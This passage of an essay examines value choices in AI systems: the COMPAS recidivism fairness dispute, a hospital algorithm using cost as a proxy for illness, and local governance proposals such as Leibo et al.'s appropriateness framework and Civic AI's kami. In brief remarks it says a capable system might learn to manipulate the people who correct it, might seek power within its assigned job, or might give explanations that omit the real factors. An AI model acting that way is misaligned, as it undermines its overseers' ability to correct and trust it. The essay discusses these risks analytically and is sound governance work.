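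American prisons show how much the task and the right of appeal can matter. According to iXBT's *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026), Michigan plans to pilot a program from December 2026 that sorts prisoners into five security levels, a job that panels of prison staff used to do. Its non-profit supplier, Recidiviz, describes its mission as helping to find people who qualify for education, retraining or release. Prison records could presumably serve either purpose. The article also describes a similar program in Louisiana that rated a 70-year-old wheelchair user with a clean disciplinary record as a moderate risk. The rating automatically ended his eligibility for parole, so nobody had to weigh his age or health against it.

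### From the cost of mistakes to a threshold

A short formula connects the weighing of errors to the threshold. Let q be a pupil's predicted risk of dropping out, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. If the district assigns a mentor, there is a chance of 1 − q that the pupil would have stayed anyway, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × c_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is q × c_FN. Assigning a mentor is the cheaper course when

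$$q > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If the district thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If it thinks they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A pupil with a predicted risk of 0.3 gets a mentor under the first judgement but not the second, even though the model and its estimate are the same.

The formula assumes that the estimates are accurate (of 100 pupils who score 0.3, about 30 leave), that correct decisions have no downside, and that the district has only two options. It doesn't determine how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites criminal justice estimates that failing to flag a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as flagging a harmless person. Those ratios correspond to thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.06. In the Florida data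 she studied, 39% of white defendants and 51% of black defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. Even the lower ratio would put the average defendant of either race above the threshold, and a court that applied it strictly would treat a very large share of defendants as dangerous.

The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm might mean a defendant loses his job or spends several weeks in jail, while a miss might leave a stranger injured. Berlin thought no formula could settle how to weigh such harms against each other. Combining them into one score requires someone to choose a ratio, and calling that score a "risk level" hides the choice.

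In many organisations, the budget determines the cutoff. If the school district has 50 mentors, it will probably assign them to the 50 pupils with the highest scores. If the fiftieth pupil has a predicted risk of 0.4, the district is acting as though a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there would defend that ratio.

### The COMPAS recidivism scores

The best-known dispute over a narrow system's values concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that made it, calculated each defendant's score from 137 questions, some of which the defendant answered. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

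ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation tested the algorithm's scores in 2016. Its reporters made a public records request and obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept only the scores that officials had produced before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if police arrested him for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. To compare errors, they used 7,214 defendants and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

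| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Some critics objected that a medium score should not count as a prediction of crime. When the reporters counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating.

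Northpointe replied by citing the last row of the table, where a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both races. This property is called predictive parity. Separate researchers led by Anthony Flores argued that the right test was calibration, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS passed that test too, at least approximately. The two sides mostly read the same data correctly but disagreed about which numbers a fair system should equalise.

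### Why the definitions of fairness conflict

No adjustment could have satisfied everyone. Chouldechova derived an equation that connects the rows of the table:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags as high risk. The base rate p is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag.

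An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows how the equation follows from counting. In both groups, 60% of the people the system flags go on to reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and the system misses 40% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.4).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the system flags | 300 | 180 |
| All the people whom it flags | 500 | 300 |
| People whom it flags in error | 200 | 120 |
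| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the system catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B. If the base rates differ, a system with equal predictive values must have unequal false positives, unequal misses, or both. Only perfect prediction avoids this, because it would bring the false positive rate to zero in both groups. COMPAS was far from perfect, correctly ranking the risk of a random pair of defendants about 64% of the time.

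A developer can choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that if the Broward County system equalised false positives between the races while keeping predictive values equal, it would miss about 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. In some cases she prefers to give up equal predictive values, for instance by setting a different threshold for each race. That would narrow the gap in errors, but two people with the same score might then be treated differently because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

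How much each error matters depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Suppose a medium or high score added 12 months to a sentence. By ProPublica's figures, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants. If the same score led to an offer of job training, a false positive would probably do the defendant no harm, and the error to worry about would be a false negative. The choice of task thus affects which definition of fairness makes sense.

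All these figures also depend on a label that the police helped create. A court wants to know who commits new crimes, but the records list only the people police caught. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national statistics she used. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have a group of 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit a new crime, and police catch 60% of the offenders in the first and 40% in the second. The recorded base rates will be 24% and 16%. Software that predicts those records perfectly will rate the first group as more dangerous, and an auditor who checks it against the same records will find no error.

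### What followed the COMPAS dispute

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that the reporters had built their two-year sample incorrectly, which gave an overall reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of the correct 36.2%. The mistake also affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity at the centre of the story remained.

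Courts kept using the scores. According to Dnews' *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge could consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, even though the defendant could not examine the company's method. The court required written warnings with the scores. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained online volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which was correct about 65% of the time. This reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it doesn't show that courts would do better without such tools. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical instruments tend to predict more accurately than professionals do.

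Northpointe is now called Equivant. Similar tools have spread. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the US Justice Department's 2025 list of AI uses includes programs that predict misconduct by new federal prisoners and reoffending by current ones.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute argued mainly about errors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study of American hospitals by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found a larger problem in the choice of what to predict. The study examined commercial software that selects patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

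The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. They followed 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

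At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fair version by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

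The software did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and it did that well for both races. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty in reaching a clinic, and distrust of doctors. Whatever the reason, software that correctly predicted low spending would rate these patients as needing little help.

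To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three new models with the same data and method, changing only what each one predicted. Among the patients each model placed in its top 3%, the share who were black was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones. The total-cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model's. A hospital that cared mainly about its budget would have had a reason to prefer the total-cost model, but its usual measures of accuracy would not have shown that this model selected fewer black patients.

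Changing the label can fix one problem but leave others. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that relied on factors such as past colon cancer screening and sinusitis. These have no real connection with strokes, but people who see doctors often are more likely to have them on record. Such a model may perform worse for people who seldom see a doctor, even if its label is accurate.

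The manufacturer repeated the hospital study's analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The study did not name the product, and eight large health insurers declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. New York's regulators identified the product as Impact Pro, which a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group sold. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the regulators told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive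 of cost, which is what it was designed to do". In a 2024 memo described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the state's financial regulator made insurers responsible for biased decisions on underwriting and prices even when the software came from another company. It also told them to look for a less biased alternative if a test found a disproportionate effect on one group.

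### What outsiders can check

Despite these cases, narrow systems may still be better than general ones at sparing people from other people's values. The strongest argument for this is in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about British policing that has not yet been peer reviewed. Relins and Birks accept that narrow systems have done harm in criminal justice, but argue that people can find and measure this harm because the task and outputs are limited, whereas a general-purpose model removes those limits.

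The developers of a narrow system decide before training what counts as a correct answer, so anyone who has the system's scores and the outcomes can count its errors. When a police force asks a general-purpose model to summarise a case file, there is no agreed standard for judging the summary's accuracy. The summary may mislead by leaving out an alibi, even if every sentence in it is true.

An auditor can also compare a narrow system's error rates between groups, as ProPublica did. A general-purpose model's bias may lie in its wording. For example, it might describe one man as "aggressive" and another, who behaved the same way, as "distressed". Finding such patterns across thousands of reports takes careful reading, and the findings may not apply after the supplier updates the model.

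A general-purpose model's answers are also harder to explain. An analyst can find out what drives a narrow system's score by changing one input at a time, or the developer can choose a model simple enough for people to read. A general-purpose model can generate reasons for its answer, but experiments have found that these reasons often leave out the factors that produced it. Relins and Birks think a convincing false explanation is more dangerous than none, because the officer who reads it has no way to tell that it is false.

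They make a similar argument about accountability. A risk score gives an officer one piece of information, and the officer can add what he knows about the person and take responsibility for the decision. A written analysis does the officer's work for him. He would have to read the whole file to find out whether the analysis omits something important, and then the software would have saved him no time.

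Building a narrow system requires labelled data and specialists, and its builders have to ask what they are predicting and how often the predictions are wrong. With a general-purpose model, an officer can start a new use by writing a prompt, and nobody has to ask those questions. This is another reason Relins and Birks want public services to prefer narrow tools where suitable ones are available.

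The COMPAS dispute supports much of this. If a chatbot had written a paragraph about each of the 7,214 defendants, the reporters would first have had to decide which paragraphs counted as a prediction of crime, and Northpointe could have contested every decision.

Still, part of the argument is more about the form of the output than the breadth of the model. A court could instruct a general-purpose model to return only a number from 1 to 10, and reporters could then compile the same table of errors. Relins and Birks reply that narrow packaging does not remove the model's properties. Their reply is persuasive about explanations and about training data that nobody outside the company can inspect, but less so about accuracy and error rates. An auditor can calculate those from the outputs and outcomes alone, though the results may not hold after the model is updated.

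Narrow systems are also harder to check in practice than the argument implies. A narrow task makes a check possible, but someone still has to release the data and pay for the work. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, most of which had undergone only one or two validity studies, frequently by the tools' own developers. Its reporters chose Broward County for their analysis partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. They reported that Northpointe told them its formula included education and employment but kept the calculations secret. Michigan officials expect their new program to predict violence about 30% better but, according to iXBT, have not disclosed the data behind that figure. Even in medicine, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing whether models in use will produce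 biased results.

The hospital study also raises doubts about human oversight. The doctors there had the role that Relins and Birks recommend, with a simple score and knowledge of their own patients. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from the same group, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, perhaps because a score that ranks patients by cost looks much like one that ranks them by need.

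### Seeing a choice and having a say in it

Northpointe's score would have been a case of value imposition even if the company had published everything about it. A defendant in Broward County could then have read that unemployment raised his score, and perhaps worked out by how much, but he would have had no say in whether it should and no way to ask for a different company's test.

Inspection helps people who already have some authority. New York's regulators could confront UnitedHealth because researchers had published the evidence, and the manufacturer could change its label because it owned the software. The patients had neither kind of power, and a woman whose score fell just short of the cut-off probably never knew that the score existed.

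A simple output also doesn't settle what the system should predict. Two patients might be competing for the last place in the hospital's program: a man who is extremely ill but whom a nurse could do little to help, and a woman who is less ill but whom regular visits would probably keep out of hospital. A model that predicts illness would favour the man, while one that predicts benefit would favour the woman. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals avoid the problem by assuming that the sickest patients will benefit most. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* calls an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs, which in effect favours the man. An audit can establish which principle a model follows, but auditors who agree on the results could still disagree about who should get the place.

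Relins and Birks write that with narrow AI "what it meant to be right was never in question", because the developers settled it when they defined the task. UnitedHealth relied on its product's task definition when it argued that the model was accurate about cost, but regulators were asking why cost should decide who gets a nurse.

A hospital that disliked this way of deciding which patients deserved attention could not easily have avoided it by changing suppliers, because most of the many narrow systems available probably used it too. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used programs of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies had also built similar tools.

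## The case for many locally governed systems

A hospital that can choose among ten programs gains little if all ten predict cost. Some researchers therefore argue that the people who use an AI system should also set its rules. They disagree about what has to be local. In one proposal, communities adapt a shared general-purpose model. In another, each community runs its own small system, which does one job and then shuts down.

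### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the philosophical case in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names. They object to an assumption they find in much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI act as people want. The assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, is that rational people would all arrive at the same values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free of bias and coercion. On this view, today's disagreements are largely mistakes that ideal reflection would remove. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

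Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Geometers can replace the postulate and get a different but consistent geometry that suits the surface of a sphere. They think safety research can likewise do without convergence, and they give several reasons why it should. Many disagreements persist even when people get more education and more time to think. Trying to build one correct set of values into AI may also become coercive towards people who don't share those values. And people cannot easily tell which of their own rules are universal. A child who is scolded both for hitting her brother and for eating with the wrong hand has no obvious way to know that only the rule against hitting exists nearly everywhere.

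Some alignment researchers reply that they never assumed convergence. Many of them believe that an intelligent system could have any goal, and they understand Yudkowsky's proposal as acting only where people's wishes already agree. Their main worry is that a powerful AI might kill everyone, and cultures hardly differ in wanting to prevent that. Leibo and colleagues answer that even preventing extinction forces choices about who bears the costs and which parts of human life to preserve. Any particular plan does force such choices, but a community that rejects Yudkowsky's ethics still needs an AI that won't kill its members. Leibo and colleagues' proposal is therefore better understood as an addition to work on control than as a replacement for it. They expect some misalignment to remain and ask how societies can keep it from causing violent conflict.

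Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that cultures will converge on questions of fact, because standards of evidence differ between cultures too. This goes further than they need to go, since their case for local rules requires only that better information can't settle every dispute, and elsewhere in the paper they accept that it can settle some. Two villages can reasonably set different rules about whether a clinic's assistant should give a diagnosis first to the patient or to the eldest son, but they can't both be right if they disagree about whether an antibiotic cures the infection.

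### What the four principles require

Leibo and colleagues call their alternative the appropriateness framework. They treat most AI failures as behaviour that is wrong for the setting, such as a technical support assistant telling an off-colour joke that would be fine from a comedy-writing assistant. A developer who doesn't know whether the user is in a quiet library or a casino has to choose defaults that suit the stricter setting, which makes the system bland everywhere. Even a model that could handle every setting would have to be bland if it used the same manners in all of them.

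The framework has four principles. A Catholic hospice that wants an assistant for staff and families would apply them roughly as follows:

1. Contextual grounding: the assistant gets information about the place, the people and the occasion. It should know whether it is talking to a nurse or to a man whose wife died that morning.
2. Community customisation: the hospice shapes the norms, within limits set by the wider society. It might decide that the assistant will refer questions about assisted dying to a doctor.
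3. Continual adaptation: the assistant keeps learning from approval and disapproval. If older patients dislike being called by their first names, it should stop.
4. Polycentric governance: several overlapping bodies share the decisions. The patient chooses the language, the hospice the tone, the software company the security settings, and a regulator the rules on medical advice.

The first principle puts privacy at risk, because the knowledge that makes the assistant tactful is also sensitive. Leibo and colleagues recommend measures such as processing data on the user's own device. The third principle creates a different risk, since a capable system might learn to manipulate the people who correct it. Leibo and colleagues respond that societies should build decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack. Such feedback would be desirable, but they do not explain how to build it.

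The framework is an argument for narrow systems, but not for narrow models. Leibo and colleagues say that many local systems could branch off from one general model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety limits. A steerable model with enough context could largely meet the first three principles. The fourth is harder because it concerns who has authority, which a model's provider can't supply by adding another setting. The framework therefore supports the imposition claim, particularly the steps about communities being able to change their systems and actually doing so. It doesn't show that a system with narrow abilities is easier to contain.

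### Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have a more detailed plan called Civic AI. Green and Tang (2025) introduced its principles in a podcast, and RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026) reports the formal launch in March 2026. The plan draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's work in care ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another instead of from rules or outcomes. Its six principles are the "6-Pack of Care":

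1. Attentiveness: find out what the people closest to a problem can see that institutions miss.
2. Responsibility: say who is accountable, what authority they have, and what happens if they fail.
3. Competence: show that the system works, that people can check its decisions, and that its failures stay small.
4. Responsiveness: let people whom the system harms contest the result and force a repair.
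5. Solidarity: use common standards, so that systems can cooperate and users can leave.
6. Symbiosis: keep each system local, limited and ready to shut down.

The first five correspond to Tronto's phases of care, and Tang and Green added the sixth to stop caring systems from competing until one of them dominates. They call the basic unit a kami, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or grove. A river's kami doesn't try to run the forest, but software has no such inherent limit, so they would cap its computing power and data, give it an expiry date, and ban new tasks without fresh local consent. They want outside infrastructure to verify the caps, because a system could seek power even while it stays within its assigned job.

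Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* recommends building each kami as a specialist with a core that predicts but has no goals of its own, which would make it a kind of tool AI. People would decide separately which actions to authorise. The essay supports specialisation partly with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best at every class of problem. This is weak support, because the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, and the ones people care about have a lot in common. The essay is more convincing about the limits of design. An honest, narrow predictor could serve a democracy or a dictatorship equally well, and it can't give a voice to the people whose lives it affects.

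Civic AI also differs from Leibo and colleagues on how to treat facts. In the answers to critics on its website, the project reserves deliberation for disputes about values and leaves factual questions to institutions such as peer review and the courts, provided that people can challenge and correct them. A town could therefore decide how its health assistant talks about vaccines, but not whether vaccines work.

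### From commission to retirement

The website explains the life of a kami through a story about a flooded city that uses a chatbot to distribute emergency cash. The city and all the figures are fictional.

Officials begin by asking residents what they need, and turn the answers into a public document called an Engagement Contract, ideally one page long. In Civic AI, the contract covers the bot's scope, the city's obligations, the conditions for stopping the bot, and the remedies when it does harm. In the story, the city promises to decide urgent claims within 48 hours, names an official who answers for its promises, and sets money aside to compensate people. An independent board of residents, lawyers and other experts can pause the bot.

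A residents' assembly then proposes norms, and the team must adopt each one or publish its reasons for refusing. The assembly wants the bot to accept several kinds of proof of address. The team agrees to utility bills, employers' letters and statements from neighbours. It rejects bank statements because requiring them would exclude some people, and offers a sworn statement instead.

The team tests each new rule in stages. In the first, which Civic AI calls shadow mode, the bot proposes decisions on real claims but doesn't carry them out, so staff can compare them with their own decisions. The rule then applies to 10% of urgent claims, and the team withdraws it if people appeal more than 15% of the decisions. An independent audit comes before general use. For every refusal, the bot records the rule, the sources and how uncertain it was.

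The contract requires a pause if the bot refuses more than 25% of claims in any district. One night the rate in one district reaches 31%. Elena, who has no paper lease, is among those refused. The board stops the bot, restores an earlier version of the rule and has the city compensate people the bot wrongly refused. Later, speakers of a minority language complain that the bot has mistranslated the rules. In the Civic AI account, they write a translation test themselves and the project pays them for it. The bot fails the test, so uncertain cases go to bilingual staff, and every later version of the bot has to pass the test.

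After six weeks the bot shuts down. Its records and models go to the housing office, which runs a permanent water kami. The team deletes personal data after 90 days unless the person agrees to a transfer. Tang and Green want successors to inherit maps, tests and general records but never anyone's individual conversations. They worry that nobody will turn old systems off, so each kami expires by default and can't run unless it has renewed its public certification.

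These rules are specific enough to test, and some would probably need changing. If 15% of claims normally fail and each district files 20 a day, a district would by chance alone have six or more refusals, exceeding the 25% limit, on about 7% of days. A city with 15 districts would then expect roughly one false alarm a day, each of which could delay payments to people who need them. A higher limit would cause fewer delays but miss more real faults. A pilot would help a city choose a limit.

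### What Tang and Green have tried

No community has yet put a complete kami through this process, as far as the project's own examples show. The one running kami that Tang (2026) describes is jdd-kami, a model on a small computer that Tang and a colleague, Tenzin Yangtso, have supplied with their own writings and arguments. On a flight without internet access, Tang asked it to write about democracy, and it wrote about listening, which was not very surprising given its source material. The example shows that people can run such a system on hardware they own, but Tang mentions no contract or oversight board for it, and no community that it serves.

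The strongest real-world example is a 2024 public consultation in Taiwan about online advertisements in which scammers used fake videos of famous people. Tang reports that the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 by lottery to match the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. AI transcribed and summarised the discussions but made no decisions. In the end, 85% endorsed the main proposals, and the rest said they could live with them. Tang says scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

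Tang attributes the fall to giving people a voice. The new law seems a more direct cause, since it made platforms share liability for scams and required advertisers to prove who they were. Those rules would probably have worked however the government had arrived at them. The consultation may explain why the rules passed quickly and met little resistance. It took place before Tang and Green published the 6-Pack, and its participants were writing rules for companies, not for an AI system of their own.

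In another example on the Civic AI website, from long-term care, people close to the problem helped write a definition of responsible AI. The project concedes that Taiwan is a favourable setting and that its approach is untested in places with weak institutions or deep ethnic divisions. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes the framework as an invitation rather than a finished product.

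### General intelligence as a research goal

Communities can only choose among the systems that researchers know how to build, so the goals of research matter too. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of artificial general intelligence depends on choices about values. They object when researchers leave these choices unstated or treat them as purely technical, not to the choices themselves. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling a machine generally intelligent requires first deciding which abilities are worth having.

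OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence as outperforming people at most "economically valuable work". That standard excludes unpaid work, such as a daughter nursing her father. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, while Steve Wozniak suggested asking it to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. A system could meet any one of these three standards and fail the other two, so a laboratory that adopts one as its goal is also deciding what sort of work to value.

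Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should give up general intelligence as its guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and think that talk of general intelligence makes each of them worse. One is presenting value choices as technical. The trap most relevant to the choice between narrow and general systems is "generality debt". A developer who promises an assistant for everyone can postpone the question of what a school or a court needs from it. Somebody has to answer that question eventually, often after the product is in use. The paper recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals by different methods, and let more disciplines and communities help choose the goals.

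Specific goals can hide values as well. The hospital software that selected patients by predicted cost had a very specific goal, yet for years few people noticed what it implied. A specific goal gives critics something definite to examine, but they may not examine it. Postponing a decision may also be right if the people best placed to make it come later. Leibo and colleagues want the developers of a shared model to leave many choices open so that communities can make them. Whether generality creates a debt in that case depends on whether the communities actually get to decide.

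### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows what a community can do with a specific goal. It had decades of recordings of elders speaking Māori but too few fluent speakers to transcribe them. In 2018 it held a competition for people to read Māori sentences aloud. According to Karen Hao's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days. This produced around 310 hours of speech matched to text.

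Te Hiku's first model transcribed Māori with 86% accuracy. In 2024 the chip maker Nvidia reported 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Nvidia had an interest in the result, since Te Hiku used its processors and its free software for speech. If the higher figure counts words, a person would still have to correct about one word in 12. That accuracy is good enough to make an archive searchable, but probably not to produce a court record.

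The broadcaster belongs to five iwi, or tribes, of the region. It distributes its data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as guardian of the recordings and does not claim to own them. It gives access to projects that respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and return the benefits to Māori. It has since used government research funding to extend the work to other Pacific languages.

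This is good evidence that a small community can build a useful narrow system and keep control of it. But the system involves relatively few value choices, such as which dialects and spellings count as correct. Most of the community's authority comes from the licence and the ownership of the data, and the same terms could apply to recordings used in a general model. The licence binds only those who accept it. OpenAI trained its general speech model, Whisper, on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio, and Te Hiku objected in 2023 that Māori had no say in this.

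### Minorities inside a community

Local control may just move the power to impose values from a distant company to the neighbours. How much it helps depends on whether people who agree live in the same places. Suppose 60% of a country wants a school assistant to teach religious morality and 40% does not. A national vote overrules the 40%. If ten equally large towns vote separately but each has the same 60–40 split, 40% of the country is still overruled. But if five towns are 90% in favour and the other five are 30% in favour, local votes overrule only 20% of the country, half as many people as the national vote.

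Those people may be worse off than before, because their opponents now run the local school. Both proposals therefore limit what a community may do. Leibo and colleagues mention "broader societal constraints", and Civic AI includes basic rights that no assembly can trade away and a right to take one's data and leave. Leaving is realistic for a family that wants a different reading tutor, but not for a gay 14-year-old whose town has voted for an assistant that calls him sinful.

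He needs the basic rights, and some authority above the town has to enforce them. That authority will sometimes impose its values on the town. A pluralist can accept this, since believing in several real values doesn't oblige anyone to tolerate cruelty. But having many local systems won't protect him unless a court, a legislature or another body can overrule the system in his school.

### Harms that cross borders

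Taiwan's law against scam advertisements shows how a local success can cause trouble elsewhere. The Civic AI website cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta redirected the advertisements to nearby places without similar rules. Japan is now preparing its own law. Tang and Green find this encouraging because one country's success puts pressure on the next, though people in the last country to act will find it less so.

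Tang and Green generally propose that kami sign treaties on shared formats, warnings and appeals, and refer a problem upwards when a local system can't solve it. Leibo and colleagues similarly rely on courts, negotiation and other institutions that let people with different values settle disputes. Such institutions manage many conflicts, but somebody has to set them up. If an upstream village's kami takes more water for its farms, the downstream village can appeal only if both have already accepted a referee. Tang and Green admit that they have not settled who should draw the boundaries of "local" or decide when to refer a problem to a higher level.

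The hardest cases are those in which one community could endanger everyone. Leibo and colleagues observe that a global safety effort may never start if each participant waits for the others, and may later collapse if some benefit from the protection without contributing to it. Dividing authority among thousands of communities would probably make both problems worse. Even if every community follows its own rules, the combined result may be one that none of them chose.

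### Data and money

Te Hiku needed a radio audience, a large archive and thousands of volunteers. A language with 80 elderly speakers has none of these. Civic AI proposes pooling resources through openly available models, publicly funded computing power and conditions that governments attach to the AI they already buy. It also proposes "data coalitions", in which a union, congregation or tribal council bargains over its members' knowledge. Whenever a kami used that knowledge to solve a problem, its record of sources would serve as an invoice, and a fund would pay the coalition.

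This payment scheme is still a proposal, and it would reward the knowledge that software retrieves often, so instructions for flood repairs might earn more than an old song. Oversight would also cost money, since a kami needs a responsible official, a board, audits and funds for compensation. The project notes that taxpayers already pay for the harm that badly governed AI causes. It also notes that a consultation settled Taiwan's dispute over Uber in three weeks, but that was a single consultation, while a kami needs supervision for as long as it runs.

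The designers recognise that large deposits could exclude small groups, so for less risky uses they would replace the deposit with shared insurance or an automatic pause. This makes the plan more affordable for a village library, though someone would still have to read the complaints.

### Competition that wears values down

Communities may keep formal control of their AI systems and still feel pressure to give up the values they built into them. For example, two neighbouring towns might run assistants that match workers with jobs, and one town's assistant might not offer Sunday shifts because residents want a shared day of rest. If employers start recruiting through the other town's assistant, the first town has to allow Sunday shifts or lose jobs. Within a few years the two assistants may have the same rules, even though nobody overruled the first town.

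Civic AI lists several ways to change these incentives. Governments could buy only systems that outsiders can audit, offer basic public services of their own, and require platforms to let users leave without losing their contacts. These measures would help most where a public body is the main customer. They would help less in the job market, where the town may need a regional law on Sunday work, which would move the choice from the town to the region. Easy exit can also work against local values, because an employer can leave a protective system as easily as a resident can leave an oppressive one.

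### What consultation can miss

A community can take part in every stage of a project and still find that the questions misrepresent how it lives. Suppose a city asks residents to rate "the environment" from 1 to 5 before it programs a river kami. If a Māori family for whom the river is an ancestor and a family that likes to fish there both answer 5, the software will record that they agree. Critics have recently called this "ontological flattening", because it reduces different beliefs about what exists to scores on a single list.

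Surveying more people won't solve this, because the fault lies in the form of the question. Online consultation tools such as Polis, which Taiwan has used for years, are open to the same objection, since participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements. Civic AI's best counterexample is Taiwan's debate over same-sex marriage. Deliberation revealed that one side was talking mainly about the right of two individuals to marry and the other about the ties that marriage creates between families, a difference that a yes-or-no poll would have concealed. A solution then became possible, in which couples could marry without creating those family ties in law.

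It worked because both sides could state their concerns in terms the law already had. The family by the river may not be able to. Data coalitions would have the right to keep sacred knowledge from a kami, which would protect the knowledge, but the kami would then allocate water without taking it into account. The family needs procedural pluralism rather than a wider range of outputs. That would include the power to reject the survey and perhaps to insist that some decisions about the river be made without software.

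### Dependence on a distant model

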